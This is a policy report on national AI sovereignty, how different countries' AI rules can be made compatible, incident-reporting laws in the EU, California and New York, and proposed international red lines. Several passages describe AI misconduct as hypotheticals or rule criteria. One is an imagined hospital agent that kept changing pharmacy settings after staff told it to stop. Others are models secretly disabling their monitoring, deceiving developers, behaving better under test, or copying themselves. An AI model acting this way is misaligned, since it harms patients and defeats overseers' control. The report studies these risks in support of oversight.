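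Tanner and colleagues report that SEA-LION's developers first used Meta's Llama design and later moved to Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. They have also released versions based on Google's Gemma. Singapore still depends on foreign developers for its starting point, but less severely than it would with a hosted service. If Alibaba stopped publishing new versions or tightened the licence, SEA-LION would fall behind only slowly while its developers looked for another base, and they have switched before.

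Chinese law requires public chatbots to follow the government's content rules, and a Chinese model may still apply those restrictions when it is used abroad. Engineers with access to the weights can test for this and retrain the model, but without the training data they can't be sure they have found every restriction. Chinese models may also have weak safety filters. In a Cisco test that Tanner and colleagues cite, a DeepSeek model blocked none of the harmful requests, while OpenAI's o1-preview blocked 74%. Newer models have replaced both, so a ministry should repeat such tests on the version it plans to use.

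Some people in China want other countries to depend on Chinese AI. Wang's *In the age of AI sovereignty anxiety* describes an academic who urged Beijing to make its products indispensable to middle powers. That would be difficult with model weights that anyone can copy, but easier with the cloud services and chips that a Chinese company could sell alongside them.

A country that switches from Llama to Qwen still depends on cloud and chip suppliers. The UAE trained its open Falcon models on Amazon's cloud, and the software that most developers use to train models runs best on Nvidia's chips.

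### Fully open public models

Open weights do not reveal what a model was trained on. In September 2025 two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released a language model called Apertus, publishing its training data and methods as well as its weights. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters. The team trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in more than 1,000 languages, using Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano.

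Apertus shows that a country of nine million people can build a capable model in public institutions. Training the larger version took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token, which is under the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act. But Apertus was well behind the best commercial models at release, and Alps, the supercomputer used to train it, runs on Nvidia chips.

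Other countries may gain more from the published data than from the model itself. A Rwandan official could count how much Kinyarwanda text the model was trained on, which no commercial developer lets outsiders do. Rwandan engineers could then add what is missing. Tanner and colleagues caution that few countries have the computers and staff to repeat the whole training, so full openness makes a model easier for most countries to check and adapt, but they still could not rebuild it.

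### Pooling computers between states

States can also share the cost of hardware. Through EuroHPC, for example, the EU and 38 participating countries fund supercomputers in several member states. Its budget for 2021 to 2027 is at least €8.2 billion, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *Sovereign AI Will Run Faster on Shared Compute*. One of the supercomputers, LUMI, is in Kajaani, Finland. EuroHPC allocates half of LUMI's computing time to users across Europe, and the countries that co-financed the machine divide the other half according to what they paid.

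Sharing saves money because countries rarely need their full capacity at the same time. Suppose five states each need 1,000 chips for one busy month and 200 for the rest of the year. If each buys its own, they need 5,000 in total. If they share and their busy months never overlap, 1,800 are enough. In an epidemic, though, all five would want their 1,000 at once, so the states need to agree beforehand who goes first.

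EuroHPC began as a programme for scientific computing, and Europe is now trying to extend it to large AI projects. In July 2026 it invited bids for "AI gigafactories", sites meant to train frontier models. ITPro's *Nokia and Nscale team up on new Nordic AI compute consortium* reports that one group, including Nokia and the Swedish telecoms company Telia, proposes to connect existing sites across the Nordic and Baltic countries. The EU aims to invest €30 billion in AI capacity, less than a tenth of Leicht's estimate for an allied frontier model. The Paris Peace Forum is more optimistic. According to its blueprint, frontier training costs are still within reach if states pool computers, data and researchers. The two may cover different costs, since a single training run costs much less than four years of keeping up with companies that train several models a year.

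Sharing capacity replaces some dependence on companies with dependence on other governments. Finland could, in principle, deny its partners access to the LUMI supercomputer. Unlike cloud customers, the partners have an agreed share of the supercomputer and a say in how it runs, but only because they accepted common rules. Pooled capacity is therefore a kind of international agreement, and its members need to read its terms as carefully as they would a treaty's.

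### Standards that make it possible to leave

Most states will keep buying at least some AI from abroad. Technical interoperability can make those purchases safer because it lets states switch suppliers more easily. Donahoe and Komaitis (2026) argue in *Why AI Sovereignty Depends on Interoperability Standards* that control over how systems connect matters more to middle powers than owning every layer of the technology. They want governments to require open interfaces and portable systems in public contracts, and to keep the data for tuning models in formats that any supplier can use.

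These connections matter more as companies sell AI agents, which look things up and act in other software. If each supplier links agents to a hospital's records in its own way, the hospital must rebuild every link when it changes supplier. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to tools and databases, and a year later handed it to a body under the non-profit Linux Foundation. A hospital that uses the protocol can, in principle, keep its links and replace the model. But the companies with the most engineers in such bodies are largely American, so a government that sends nobody will have little say in how the protocol develops.

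Even with good standards, changing the supplier of a triage model takes several steps:

| What the ministry must deal with | How standards help | What they leave to do |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records | A common format makes them easy to export | Checking that nothing went missing |
| Links to other hospital software | An open protocol lets the new model use the same links | New permissions and security checks |
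| Local tuning | The examples can tune another model | Paying for the tuning again, since the old supplier keeps the tuned weights |
| Proof of safety | A shared test format makes results comparable | A new test on local patients |
| Staff | Very little | Training nurses on the new model's habits and mistakes |

Proving that a new model is safe may be the slowest part of switching suppliers. A ministry needs to test each model on roughly 2,300 confirmed emergencies, by the usual statistical conventions, to tell one that misses one emergency in a hundred from one that misses two. A small country might take months to collect that many, and if the previous supplier held the records of past cases, the ministry would have to start from nothing. Keeping its own test cases outside any supplier's system is one of the cheapest ways for a ministry to stay able to change suppliers.

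Buyers can write much of this into contracts. They could require a full data export every year and a one-day practice run in which hospitals use the backup model. Neighbouring countries could adopt the same terms, as Donahoe and Komaitis suggest, because a supplier may be less likely to ignore six small markets than one.

Standards do nothing about some forms of lock-in. If only one company's model is good enough, users have no adequate alternative, even with an open interface. Two suppliers may rent the same cloud, and almost all suppliers use chips from the same Taiwanese factories. Easy switching also doesn't change which government can give a supplier orders.

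### Sovereignty as protectionism

A government can use all of these arguments to favour its own companies. Tanner and colleagues criticise parts of the EU's strategy as insular because they increase domestic production and ring-fence markets. If every country did the same, companies would have to build a separate product for each market or leave the smaller ones, where hospitals would then pay more for worse tools. A government can also use a sovereign system to watch or censor its citizens, with no foreign supplier that could refuse.

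But the AI market is already concentrated, and a new supplier can widen the choice for everyone. Airbus, which Tanner and colleagues mention as a precedent for pooling AI, began as a European project with state support. The United States challenged its subsidies at the World Trade Organization from 2004 until a truce in 2021. Airlines still gained a strong second maker of large aircraft, and American airlines buy its planes too.

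A rule that hospitals must buy from a national company excludes every foreign supplier, however good. A rule that hospitals must be able to replace any supplier within ninety days lets foreign companies compete and also protects hospitals from a domestic monopoly. If a foreign company could comply with a rule only by changing its owners, and not by changing its product, the rule is protectionist.

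Sometimes the concern is ownership, as the June order showed. A ministry could then reasonably require one of its two suppliers to come from outside the United States, or keep a domestic fallback for emergency care. Either measure would protect patients from a single foreign order without closing the rest of the market.

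## How different national rules can be made compatible

A company that sells a triage model in ten countries may have to satisfy ten sets of rules, each reasonable by itself. CEIMIA's *Policy Brief*, which summarises the study by Faveri and colleagues at the same Montreal research centre, lists the advantage this gives large companies among the drawbacks of fragmentation. Governments can reduce the duplication without passing identical laws, but the measures that save companies the most work require one government to act on another's judgement, while those that leave governments almost entirely free to decide for themselves save fairly little.

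### Shared vocabulary and mapping tables

Regulators in two countries cannot combine their incident reports until they define an incident the same way. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. That September the European Commission (2025) wrote in draft guidance that it would seek to align incident monitoring under the AI Act with the OECD framework wherever possible.

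A government that adopts the framework still decides who must report, how quickly and under what penalty. It gives up only its own wording for the reporting form. However, the wording of a shared form limits what anyone can learn from the reports, just as the design of a shared test limits what anyone can learn from the results.

Shared words can also hide disagreement. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2026) cites NATO's six common principles for AI as a useful shared vocabulary but warns that terms such as "privacy" and "security" still mean different things in different legal systems. Measurement methods are easier to share. CEIMIA describes an EU project called NanoDefine, which began when laboratories and manufacturers were classifying nanomaterials by different methods. Its members agreed on definitions, validated measurement methods, and built a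 software tool that both companies and regulators could use.

A mapping table, or crosswalk, lists the requirements of one framework beside the matching requirements of another. In October 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a crosswalk between NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and Singapore's AI Verify. The NIST framework is a voluntary guide built around four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and AI Verify is a testing framework built around eleven principles, such as fairness and robustness. A company that has documented its work for one can look up how much of the other it has already covered. The two governments gave up almost no sovereignty, because neither had to change its framework and either can still revise its own at any time.

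Two frameworks that share a row in the table cover the same topic but may have different requirements. Howell and Ifayemi observed in *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* (2024) that NIST's framework does not recommend specific tests or metrics, so a company could follow NIST's advice on testing with a test that falls well short of Singapore's.

The tables also need upkeep. Connecting eight frameworks in pairs takes 28 tables, and revising any one framework puts seven of them out of date. Mapping the other seven to one central framework takes only seven tables, but whoever writes the central framework gains influence, because a requirement with no counterpart there drops out of the comparison.

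### Standards that legislatures borrow

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 by two international standards bodies, sets out how an organisation should manage AI. The organisation must assign responsibility for risks, assess them, keep records and audit itself, and an outside auditor can certify that it does. The certificate is evidence of orderly management, but not that any particular triage model is safe.

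A legislature incorporates a standard by reference when it names the standard in a law instead of writing its own rules. If the law names the 2023 edition, later editions have no effect until the legislature votes again, but if it names the latest edition, whoever revises the standard also revises the law. A 2025 Texas AI law takes the second approach by giving companies a defence that depends partly on the most recent version of a NIST document. CEIMIA recommends incorporation by reference because it keeps laws up to date, an advantage in such a fast-moving field. But when laws update without a new vote, the legislature gives up more sovereignty than it seems to.

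In ISO, each national standards body that takes part in a committee has one vote, so Kenya's vote can count as much as Germany's. But *Position* (2026), which favours AI governance protocols modelled on ISO's, accepts that standards may entrench large companies and exclude firms from the Global South, and recommends open processes and cheap ways to comply. ISO also sells its standards, so citizens may have to pay to read rules that affect them. In March 2024, in a case about toy safety, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public has a right to see the technical standards that form part of EU law.

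Trade law gives international standards extra weight. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade obliges members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A government that prefers its own rule may therefore have to justify it to its trading partners. For the AI Act, European standards bodies are writing a separate quality-management standard instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, because the ISO standard mainly covers risks to the organisation itself, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. This lets the EU keep its own level of protection, but companies have to do some of the work twice.

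### Reporting and testing together

Governments can also collect information together and leave each country to decide what to do with it. In 2023 the G7 agreed the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Howell and Ifayemi pointed out that the code called for transparency reports with "meaningful information" but gave no guidance on what that meant. The OECD filled part of the gap with a questionnaire, which it tested in 2024 and opened to all companies in February 2025. It published the first answers, from about twenty organisations, that April.

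Each company fills in the OECD form once, and any government can read it. No government has to act on the answers, so none gives up any sovereignty. But the OECD does not check the answers, and companies choose how much to disclose.

Joint testing produces evidence that does not depend on AI companies' own accounts. Government testing bodies from ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025). They run the same tests on the same model and compare the results. In one exercise they tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Swahili. The models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and the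 AI model that graded the answers sometimes disagreed with human graders.

The disagreement between graders was at least as useful as the scores, because two institutes need to know whether a difference comes from the model or from their own methods before they can rely on each other's results. Members don't have to accept any finding or change any rule, and mainly give up some secrecy about how they test. Rwanda is not a member, though, and Kinyarwanda was not one of the ten languages, so Rwanda's health ministry learned only indirectly what to expect.

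### Accepting another country's verdict

Mutual recognition saves companies much more, since a product that passes in one country need not be tested again in the other, but it is slow to arrange. In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed to recognise each other's product tests and factory inspections in several sectors. The part on telecommunications equipment worked. The American medicines regulator, however, did not finish recognising the inspectorates of all EU member states until 2019, although both sides were rich, experienced and checking the same kind of factory.

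Recognition of foreign certificates is slow for a good reason. Suppose Kenya's laboratory mistakenly passes 5 of every 100 unsafe triage models, and a partner's laboratory passes 20. Once Kenya accepts the partner's certificates, developers of doubtful models will go to the partner's laboratory. Kenya could then admit 20 of every 100 unsafe models without changing its law. A state that recognises foreign certificates relies on the foreign tester's competence and needs to know if that competence declines.

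Car regulation shows how countries can limit their commitments. Under a 1958 UN agreement, a country chooses which of the UN's vehicle regulations to apply. It must then accept approvals that other participating countries issue under those regulations, but it can stop applying any of them with one year's notice. Chin and colleagues report that South Korea has aligned its rules with the UN regulation on automated lane-keeping, and that Britain requires compliance with the one on vehicle cybersecurity. Countries can therefore give up some sovereignty one regulation at a time. An agreement on AI tests could work the same way, starting with cybersecurity tests and leaving medical ones for later.

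A government can also act alone, by examining another country's rules and declaring them good enough. The EU does this for personal data through "adequacy" decisions, which let companies send Europeans' data to countries whose protection the European Commission has judged essentially equivalent to the EU's own. South Korea received one in December 2021. The Commission gave up little, because it can withdraw the decision. Korea had to do more, and during the talks in 2020 it gave its privacy regulator greater independence, which was one of the Commission's concerns.

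Under this arrangement, the applicant country bears most of the loss of sovereignty, because it adapts its law to a test that it did not write and cannot appeal against. Korea may well have wanted a stronger regulator anyway, but a country that did not would be adopting European policy in return for access that the EU could later withdraw.

### What comparative studies have found

Howell and Ifayemi's 2024 comparison is now out of date, but it was an early attempt to see whether AI rules clashed. Writing for the non-profit Partnership on AI, they examined what eight frameworks required developers to document: the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order, the NIST framework, Britain's policy papers, the Hiroshima code, the OECD's principles, the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. They read the texts, consulted experts and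 tested their ideas at a workshop in August 2024. They treated compatibility as a spectrum, ranging from two frameworks with the same content, to two that a company can obey by doing the work twice, to two that it cannot obey at once.

Howell and Ifayemi found few conflicts, largely because the frameworks contained so little detail. Several called for technical documentation, instructions for use, information about datasets or incident reports, but most of them didn't specify what those documents should contain. They expected inconsistencies to appear once the EU filled in the details, and warned against settling on a lowest common denominator. Since then, Trump has revoked one of the eight frameworks, and the EU has filled in many of the details.

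Besides nanomaterials, Faveri and colleagues studied earlier attempts at compatibility in telecommunications, the internet's protocols, and INSPIRE, an EU directive that required member states to publish maps and environmental data, such as data on river basins, in common formats. INSPIRE had phased legal deadlines and support for states with fewer resources. Cross-border analysis improved, but the technical rules proved rigid and some states lagged behind. The internet's protocols spread partly because the US government required them in its own purchases, which supports the case for requiring open interfaces in public contracts. The study cannot show which method works best, because it covers only four cases, which the researchers chose and judged themselves. Google's charitable arm funded it.

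Chin and colleagues compared rules in China, Singapore, South Korea and Britain for self-driving vehicles, education and cross-border data. Teams for each country described the rules under seven headings, such as objectives, binding measures and technical standards, though the summary and the methods chapter list somewhat different headings. The comparison is qualitative and gives no score for how compatible any two countries are. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, funded the study. The study leaves out the United States and the EU, whose rules matter most to frontier developers.

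Its material on vehicles is still informative. The four governments draw on many of the same technical standards, and China has incorporated an international standard on the functional safety of cars into its own. They differ on who pays after a crash. China presumes the driver liable even while the car is driving itself, Singapore relies on its ordinary common law, with compulsory insurance and data recorders, and Britain holds operators accountable. They also differ on data. South Korea and Singapore both take part in an international certification system for privacy, whereas China requires an assessment before certain "important data" may leave the country. Governments seem to agree more easily on technical questions than on liability or state security.

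### One incident, three reports

None of these studies traced a single event through several sets of rules, which is when a company would notice how the rules differ. Suppose that on Monday 1 February 2027 a developer in San Francisco learns that an AI agent running on its newest model changed settings in a Lyon hospital's pharmacy system and continued after staff told it to stop. A patient received the wrong dose and is seriously ill. The developer's logs point to the agent as the cause that morning, and a week later the engineers are certain. The company sells the model in Europe and in New York.

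The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how they can meet the Act's safety duties, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises its reporting rules. The code is voluntary and companies may show compliance in other ways, but the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) contains the text of California's law. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a month before the imagined incident, according to the amended text printed by the New York State Senate (2026).

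| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in October 2026 | Voluntary code, binding duty behind it | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from theft of its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The same as California's |
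| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |
| If people are in imminent danger | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | The same as California's |
| Recipient | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
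| Content | Timeline, harm, people affected, chain of events, the model's role, corrective action, root cause | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use of the model | The same as California's |
| Follow-up | Update every four weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution | Amended report optional | Amended report optional |

Both state laws appear to cover the injury in Lyon, because neither is limited to harm to people in America. New York's deadline comes first, on Thursday 4 February, because the logs gave the company reason to believe on Monday that an incident had occurred. California's reporting period starts when the company discovers the incident. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reads this as requiring certainty, which would make the period run from 8 to 23 February.

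The European deadline depends on how the company classifies the event. The code allows fifteen days for serious harm to health, which means 16 February. It allows five days if the agent's conduct counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, and two if it seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital's operation. A cautious lawyer would file by Wednesday 3 February, before anyone knows much about the cause. The company would also need its logs in good order. The code requires companies to set up ways of tracking this information in advance, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission considers this essential because such evidence is scattered and easily lost.

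A common incident report form would solve part of this problem. The EU's list already includes the date and description that the states require. Adding two fields, one for why the incident qualifies under each law and one for whether it involved internal use, would produce a nine-field form that satisfies all three regulators. The American offices could build on the template that the Commission published for its own reports in November 2025 (MLex, 2025). New York's office could require the extra European details without new legislation, because the RAISE Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements.

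The form would not change the deadlines, which reflect political choices. The two state laws define catastrophic risk the same way and require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York's governor had proposed copying California's fifteen-day deadline, but legislators insisted on 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the result another unique state standard. Both states remained free to set their own deadlines, and a company can comply with both laws by always meeting the shorter one. This seems a small burden for a handful of very large developers.

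A form would not change what counts as an incident either. If a model leaked the health records of thousands of Belgians, the EU would probably require a report and the American states would not, because nobody was injured. If a developer found that its model had been secretly switching off its monitoring, the states might require a report, but the EU might not, since its definition covers only incidents that have already led to harm. On the published facts, California would probably not have required a report of July's break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody and did far less than a billion dollars of damage, unless investigators could show that OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

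The most important gap for other countries is that a reporting form does not by itself give them access to the reports. California's statute allows its officials to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which might be broad enough to include them. Kenya would have no right to any of the three reports, even if its hospitals used the same agent. The notification treaty described earlier would create that right.

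The laws of California and New York also let a state office unilaterally designate a federal rule as "substantially equivalent" to the state's own. A developer that follows the federal rule then counts as complying with the state one, though New York still requires a copy of the report. A developer that breaks the federal rule also breaks the state law, and the office must revoke the designation if the federal rule is weakened. These conditions protect the state's standard well, but the designation covers only federal rules, so neither office can use it to accept a European report.

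### Why the EU–US data arrangements failed

The EU and the United States have tried equivalence on a large scale for personal data, and the EU's Court of Justice has twice struck the arrangement down. Under the first version, Safe Harbour, American companies certified from 2000 that they followed a set of privacy principles, and the Commission accepted this as adequate protection. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much data the agency's surveillance programmes could obtain from American internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish regulator about Facebook's transfers of his data, and the case went to the Court of Justice.

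The court annulled the Commission's decision in October 2015. It held that another country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, and that a law giving public authorities general access to the content of people's communications compromises the essence of the right to privacy. The privacy principles bound companies, but American national security law overrode them, and Europeans had no effective way to challenge the surveillance in court.

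The two governments negotiated a replacement, Privacy Shield, within months. It added written assurances about surveillance and an ombudsperson in the State Department to whom Europeans could complain. In July 2020 the court struck down Privacy Shield too. It found that American surveillance law did not limit collection to what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson was not independent enough and could not bind the intelligence agencies.

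Data transfers continued because most companies switched to standard contract clauses, which the court had upheld on condition that companies check the receiving country's law. But the clauses were an unreliable substitute. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for transfers made under them.

A third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, has applied since July 2023. It rests on an executive order by President Biden that restricts surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate, and on a new review body for complaints from Europeans. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged it, and the EU's General Court dismissed his case in September 2025. He appealed to the Court of Justice the following month, but the appeal does not suspend the framework. The General Court judged the framework on the facts of 2023, so its ruling did not depend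 on later events such as President Trump's dismissal in January 2025 of three members of the board that helps oversee surveillance.

Negotiators on both sides and thousands of companies wanted these agreements, which failed because neither side's officials could offer what the court required. The court's standard comes from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the Commission cannot bargain away. The US Supreme Court has held that the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches does not generally extend to foreigners abroad. Congress could give foreigners more protection by statute but has not gone that far, so presidents have filled the gap with orders that a successor can revoke. Recognition fails, or at least stays fragile, when one side's constitution protects people in ways the other's does not and judges can enforce the difference.

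For AI, this suggests that countries should recognise each other's measurements before their judgements. European regulators could accept an American laboratory's finding that a model wrote working attack code in 30 of 100 attempts, because the count doesn't depend on constitutional law. They could not safely accept an American regulator's view that a police force's use of face recognition was proportionate, since European courts would examine it again under the Charter. A Chinese approval of a chatbot includes a judgement about political content, which a European or American regulator would have to set aside. Even measurements can raise the same problem if the laboratory has to send patients' records abroad to make them.

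### Rules that reach abroad

A government with a large market can avoid most of this negotiation. The AI Act applies to anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers foreign providers and users of a system if people in the EU use its output. A company in Nairobi that ranks job applicants for an employer in Berlin will come under the Act's rules for high-risk systems when these take effect in December 2027, even if all its staff and servers are in Kenya. Companies that break the rules for general-purpose models risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

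Companies often find it cheaper to follow the strictest rule everywhere than to sell different versions of a product, so European law can change products sold in countries that never agreed to it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the EU's code of practice may shape global expectations for frontier AI. People in countries outside the EU may get safer products at no cost to their governments. But their governments had no vote on EU rules, and a company may follow those rules while ignoring a stricter demand from a small market.

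The Union is exercising ordinary legal sovereignty over its own market, as Kenya does when it refuses an unsafe medicine. A foreign company can stay away, and its home government keeps all its laws. This defence is weaker for the rule on outputs, because the conduct that rule governs may take place entirely in another country. Other governments now do similar things. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users, and the June order against Anthropic cut off foreigners wherever they were.

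Rules that apply to foreign companies give a powerful government less reason to negotiate a treaty, because they secure much of what it would seek from one without the concessions. The European Commission, for example, has less reason to negotiate common reporting rules with Kenya if Kenyan companies must already report to Brussels. Marwala (2026), in *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, warns of a world in which some countries and companies control the technology and the rest follow rules set by others.

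Even the EU has limited power to regulate AI abroad. The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to models sold in Europe, so they do little about a dangerous model that its developer uses only in its own laboratories in California. Foreign governments may also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital regulations he considered unfair to American companies. Meta had refused to sign the code of practice a month earlier, although it still has to obey the Act.

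Pressure of this kind can also lead to agreements, as it did when South Korea sought its adequacy decision. The AI Act allows a testing body in another country to carry out any independent assessment it requires of a high-risk system, provided that country has an agreement with the Union and the body meets equivalent requirements. If Kenya had such an agreement, a Kenyan laboratory could certify Kenyan products for European hospitals, which the Act's reach alone would not allow.

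## How narrow red lines can sit above different national rules

When a government accepts another country's certificates or privacy law, it trusts that country's judgement about which risks are acceptable. A shared prohibition requires much less trust, because the parties agree only on a short list of things nobody may do, and each keeps its own rules for everything else. The Chemical Weapons Convention works partly this way. It bans the weapons outright but leaves each member to pass its own criminal law against making them, so courts in Tokyo and Nairobi can punish the same act under different codes.

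A *red line* in AI policy is a specific use, behaviour or capability that the parties agree to forbid. Suppose several countries agree that no AI agent may copy itself to another computer without authorisation from the people responsible for it. The European Commission could enforce this through the duties that the AI Act places on developers. China could add it to the conditions for registering a chatbot, and the United States could pass a short federal law. Kenya, which has no frontier developer to supervise, could write it into its hospitals' contracts. The countries' rules on privacy, political content and medical testing would stay as different as they are now. Each government would lose little sovereignty, because it would give up only the freedom to permit something it would probably have forbidden anyway.

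### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by nine members of one of the Forum's expert councils, separates unacceptable uses of AI from unacceptable behaviour by AI systems. A limit on use applies to people. It might forbid a general to let an AI system decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, but the air force could still use the same system to forecast the weather. A limit on behaviour applies to the system, whatever its user wants. An agent that spied on people through a webcam would break such a limit even if the spying helped it fulfil an honest request.

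Courts can usually deal with forbidden uses afterwards by punishing whoever was responsible. Punishment is less useful once a system has escaped its operators, so the council members would add design requirements that apply before release, at least for the most serious harms.

Some proposals go further and forbid a capability. A rule that no system may be able to copy itself without approval covers even a model that has never tried to. This is the most intrusive kind of limit, because inspectors have to find out what a system could do as well as what it has done.

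Which states a red line constrains also depends on what it covers. A rule about nuclear launches binds the nine governments that have the weapons. A rule about AI self-copying falls mainly on companies in the United States and China. A ban on AI for mass surveillance would bind every government with a police force.

### Tests for a good candidate

The World Economic Forum group wants a red line to be clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere. Its members concede that some of their nine examples do not meet this standard. What counts as useful advice on building a weapon depends on how much the user already knows, and countries define defamation and discrimination differently.

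Rival governments need a slightly different set of tests:

- The harm is severe and crosses borders. If it stays at home, each state can deal with it alone.
- The boundary is clear. Two officials who distrust each other should reach the same verdict on the same facts.
- The parties share an interest. Each would suffer if another crossed the line and would gain little by crossing it.
- Others can detect a breach, preferably before the harm is done.

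| Candidate | Severe harm across borders | Clear boundary | Shared interest | Detectable breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides to launch a nuclear weapon | Yes | Clear for the final order, unclear for warnings and advice | Strong, even between enemies | Almost never before a launch |
| A system copies itself without authorisation | Possibly, depending on what the copies do | Fairly clear | Strong, since no government gains by losing control of its own systems | Sometimes, if copies turn up on outside computers |
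| A system helps someone build a biological weapon | Yes | Hard to draw | Strong against terrorists | By testing the model, if testers have access |
| A system carries out a damaging cyberattack by itself | Yes | Needs an agreed level of damage | Mixed, since many states hack one another | Afterwards, though tracing the source takes time |
| A government uses AI for mass surveillance of its own people | Mostly at home | Disputed | Weak | Partly, through journalists and exiles |

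No candidate passes every test. The nuclear line does worst on detection, because it is extremely hard to check from outside whether a person or a machine is making the decision. Yet it is the only one in the table that the American and Chinese presidents have jointly affirmed. Detection matters most when a party is tempted to cheat, and a state with its own reasons for keeping people in charge of its missiles needs less watching.

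Without a shared interest, countries may agree to a red line that doesn't bind them, as happened with mass surveillance. In 2021 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics that rejects mass surveillance and social scoring. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for an international agreement, points out that all 193 UNESCO members adopted it. They included China, which runs one of the world's largest camera networks. Because the recommendation isn't binding, China could adopt it without any legal obligation to reduce its surveillance.

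### What the main proposals would forbid

The most specific list comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings that have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of computing's Turing Award, signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It contains five limits:

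- No system may be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This covers creating a new system of similar or greater ability.
- No system may act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- No system may substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- No system may be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
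- No system may be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

The limit on deception protects the rest, because a safety test is worth little if the model behaves better during tests than in use.

The scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. An international audit would check each country's regulations, and access to global markets would depend on the result. Companies would deal only with their own regulators. Civil aviation works similarly: a UN agency audits how well each state oversees its airlines but does not inspect the airlines itself. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued after a meeting in Venice that September, also has developers prove their case to domestic authorities. By July 2025, participants meeting in Shanghai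 were asking for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate them, according to IDAIS.

The Beijing signatories included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer. They signed as individuals, so the statement commits no government to anything, but it is evidence that experts from rival countries can agree on wording.

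The Global Call, which the Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced at the UN in September 2025, has wider support but is less specific. More than 300 prominent people and more than 90 organisations have signed it, including Zhipu AI under its new name, Z.ai. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on operational red lines with robust enforcement. The organisers give ten examples of red lines but endorse no particular one, leaving the choice to scientists and diplomats.

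Six of the ten red lines limit how AI is used. They would prohibit states from delegating nuclear launches to AI, using weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and running mass surveillance or social scoring. They would also prohibit people from passing AI off as human, using it to make sexual images of children, and manipulating whole populations with systems more persuasive than any human expert. The other four limit AI behaviour and capabilities. They would prohibit releasing agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, AI assistance with weapons of mass destruction, unauthorised self-replication by AI, and building systems that nobody can shut down immediately. Governments have less than three months to meet the deadline and have not agreed on a list.

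Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that it was the first time the two countries had made such a statement (*On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). China's official summary made a similar point, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

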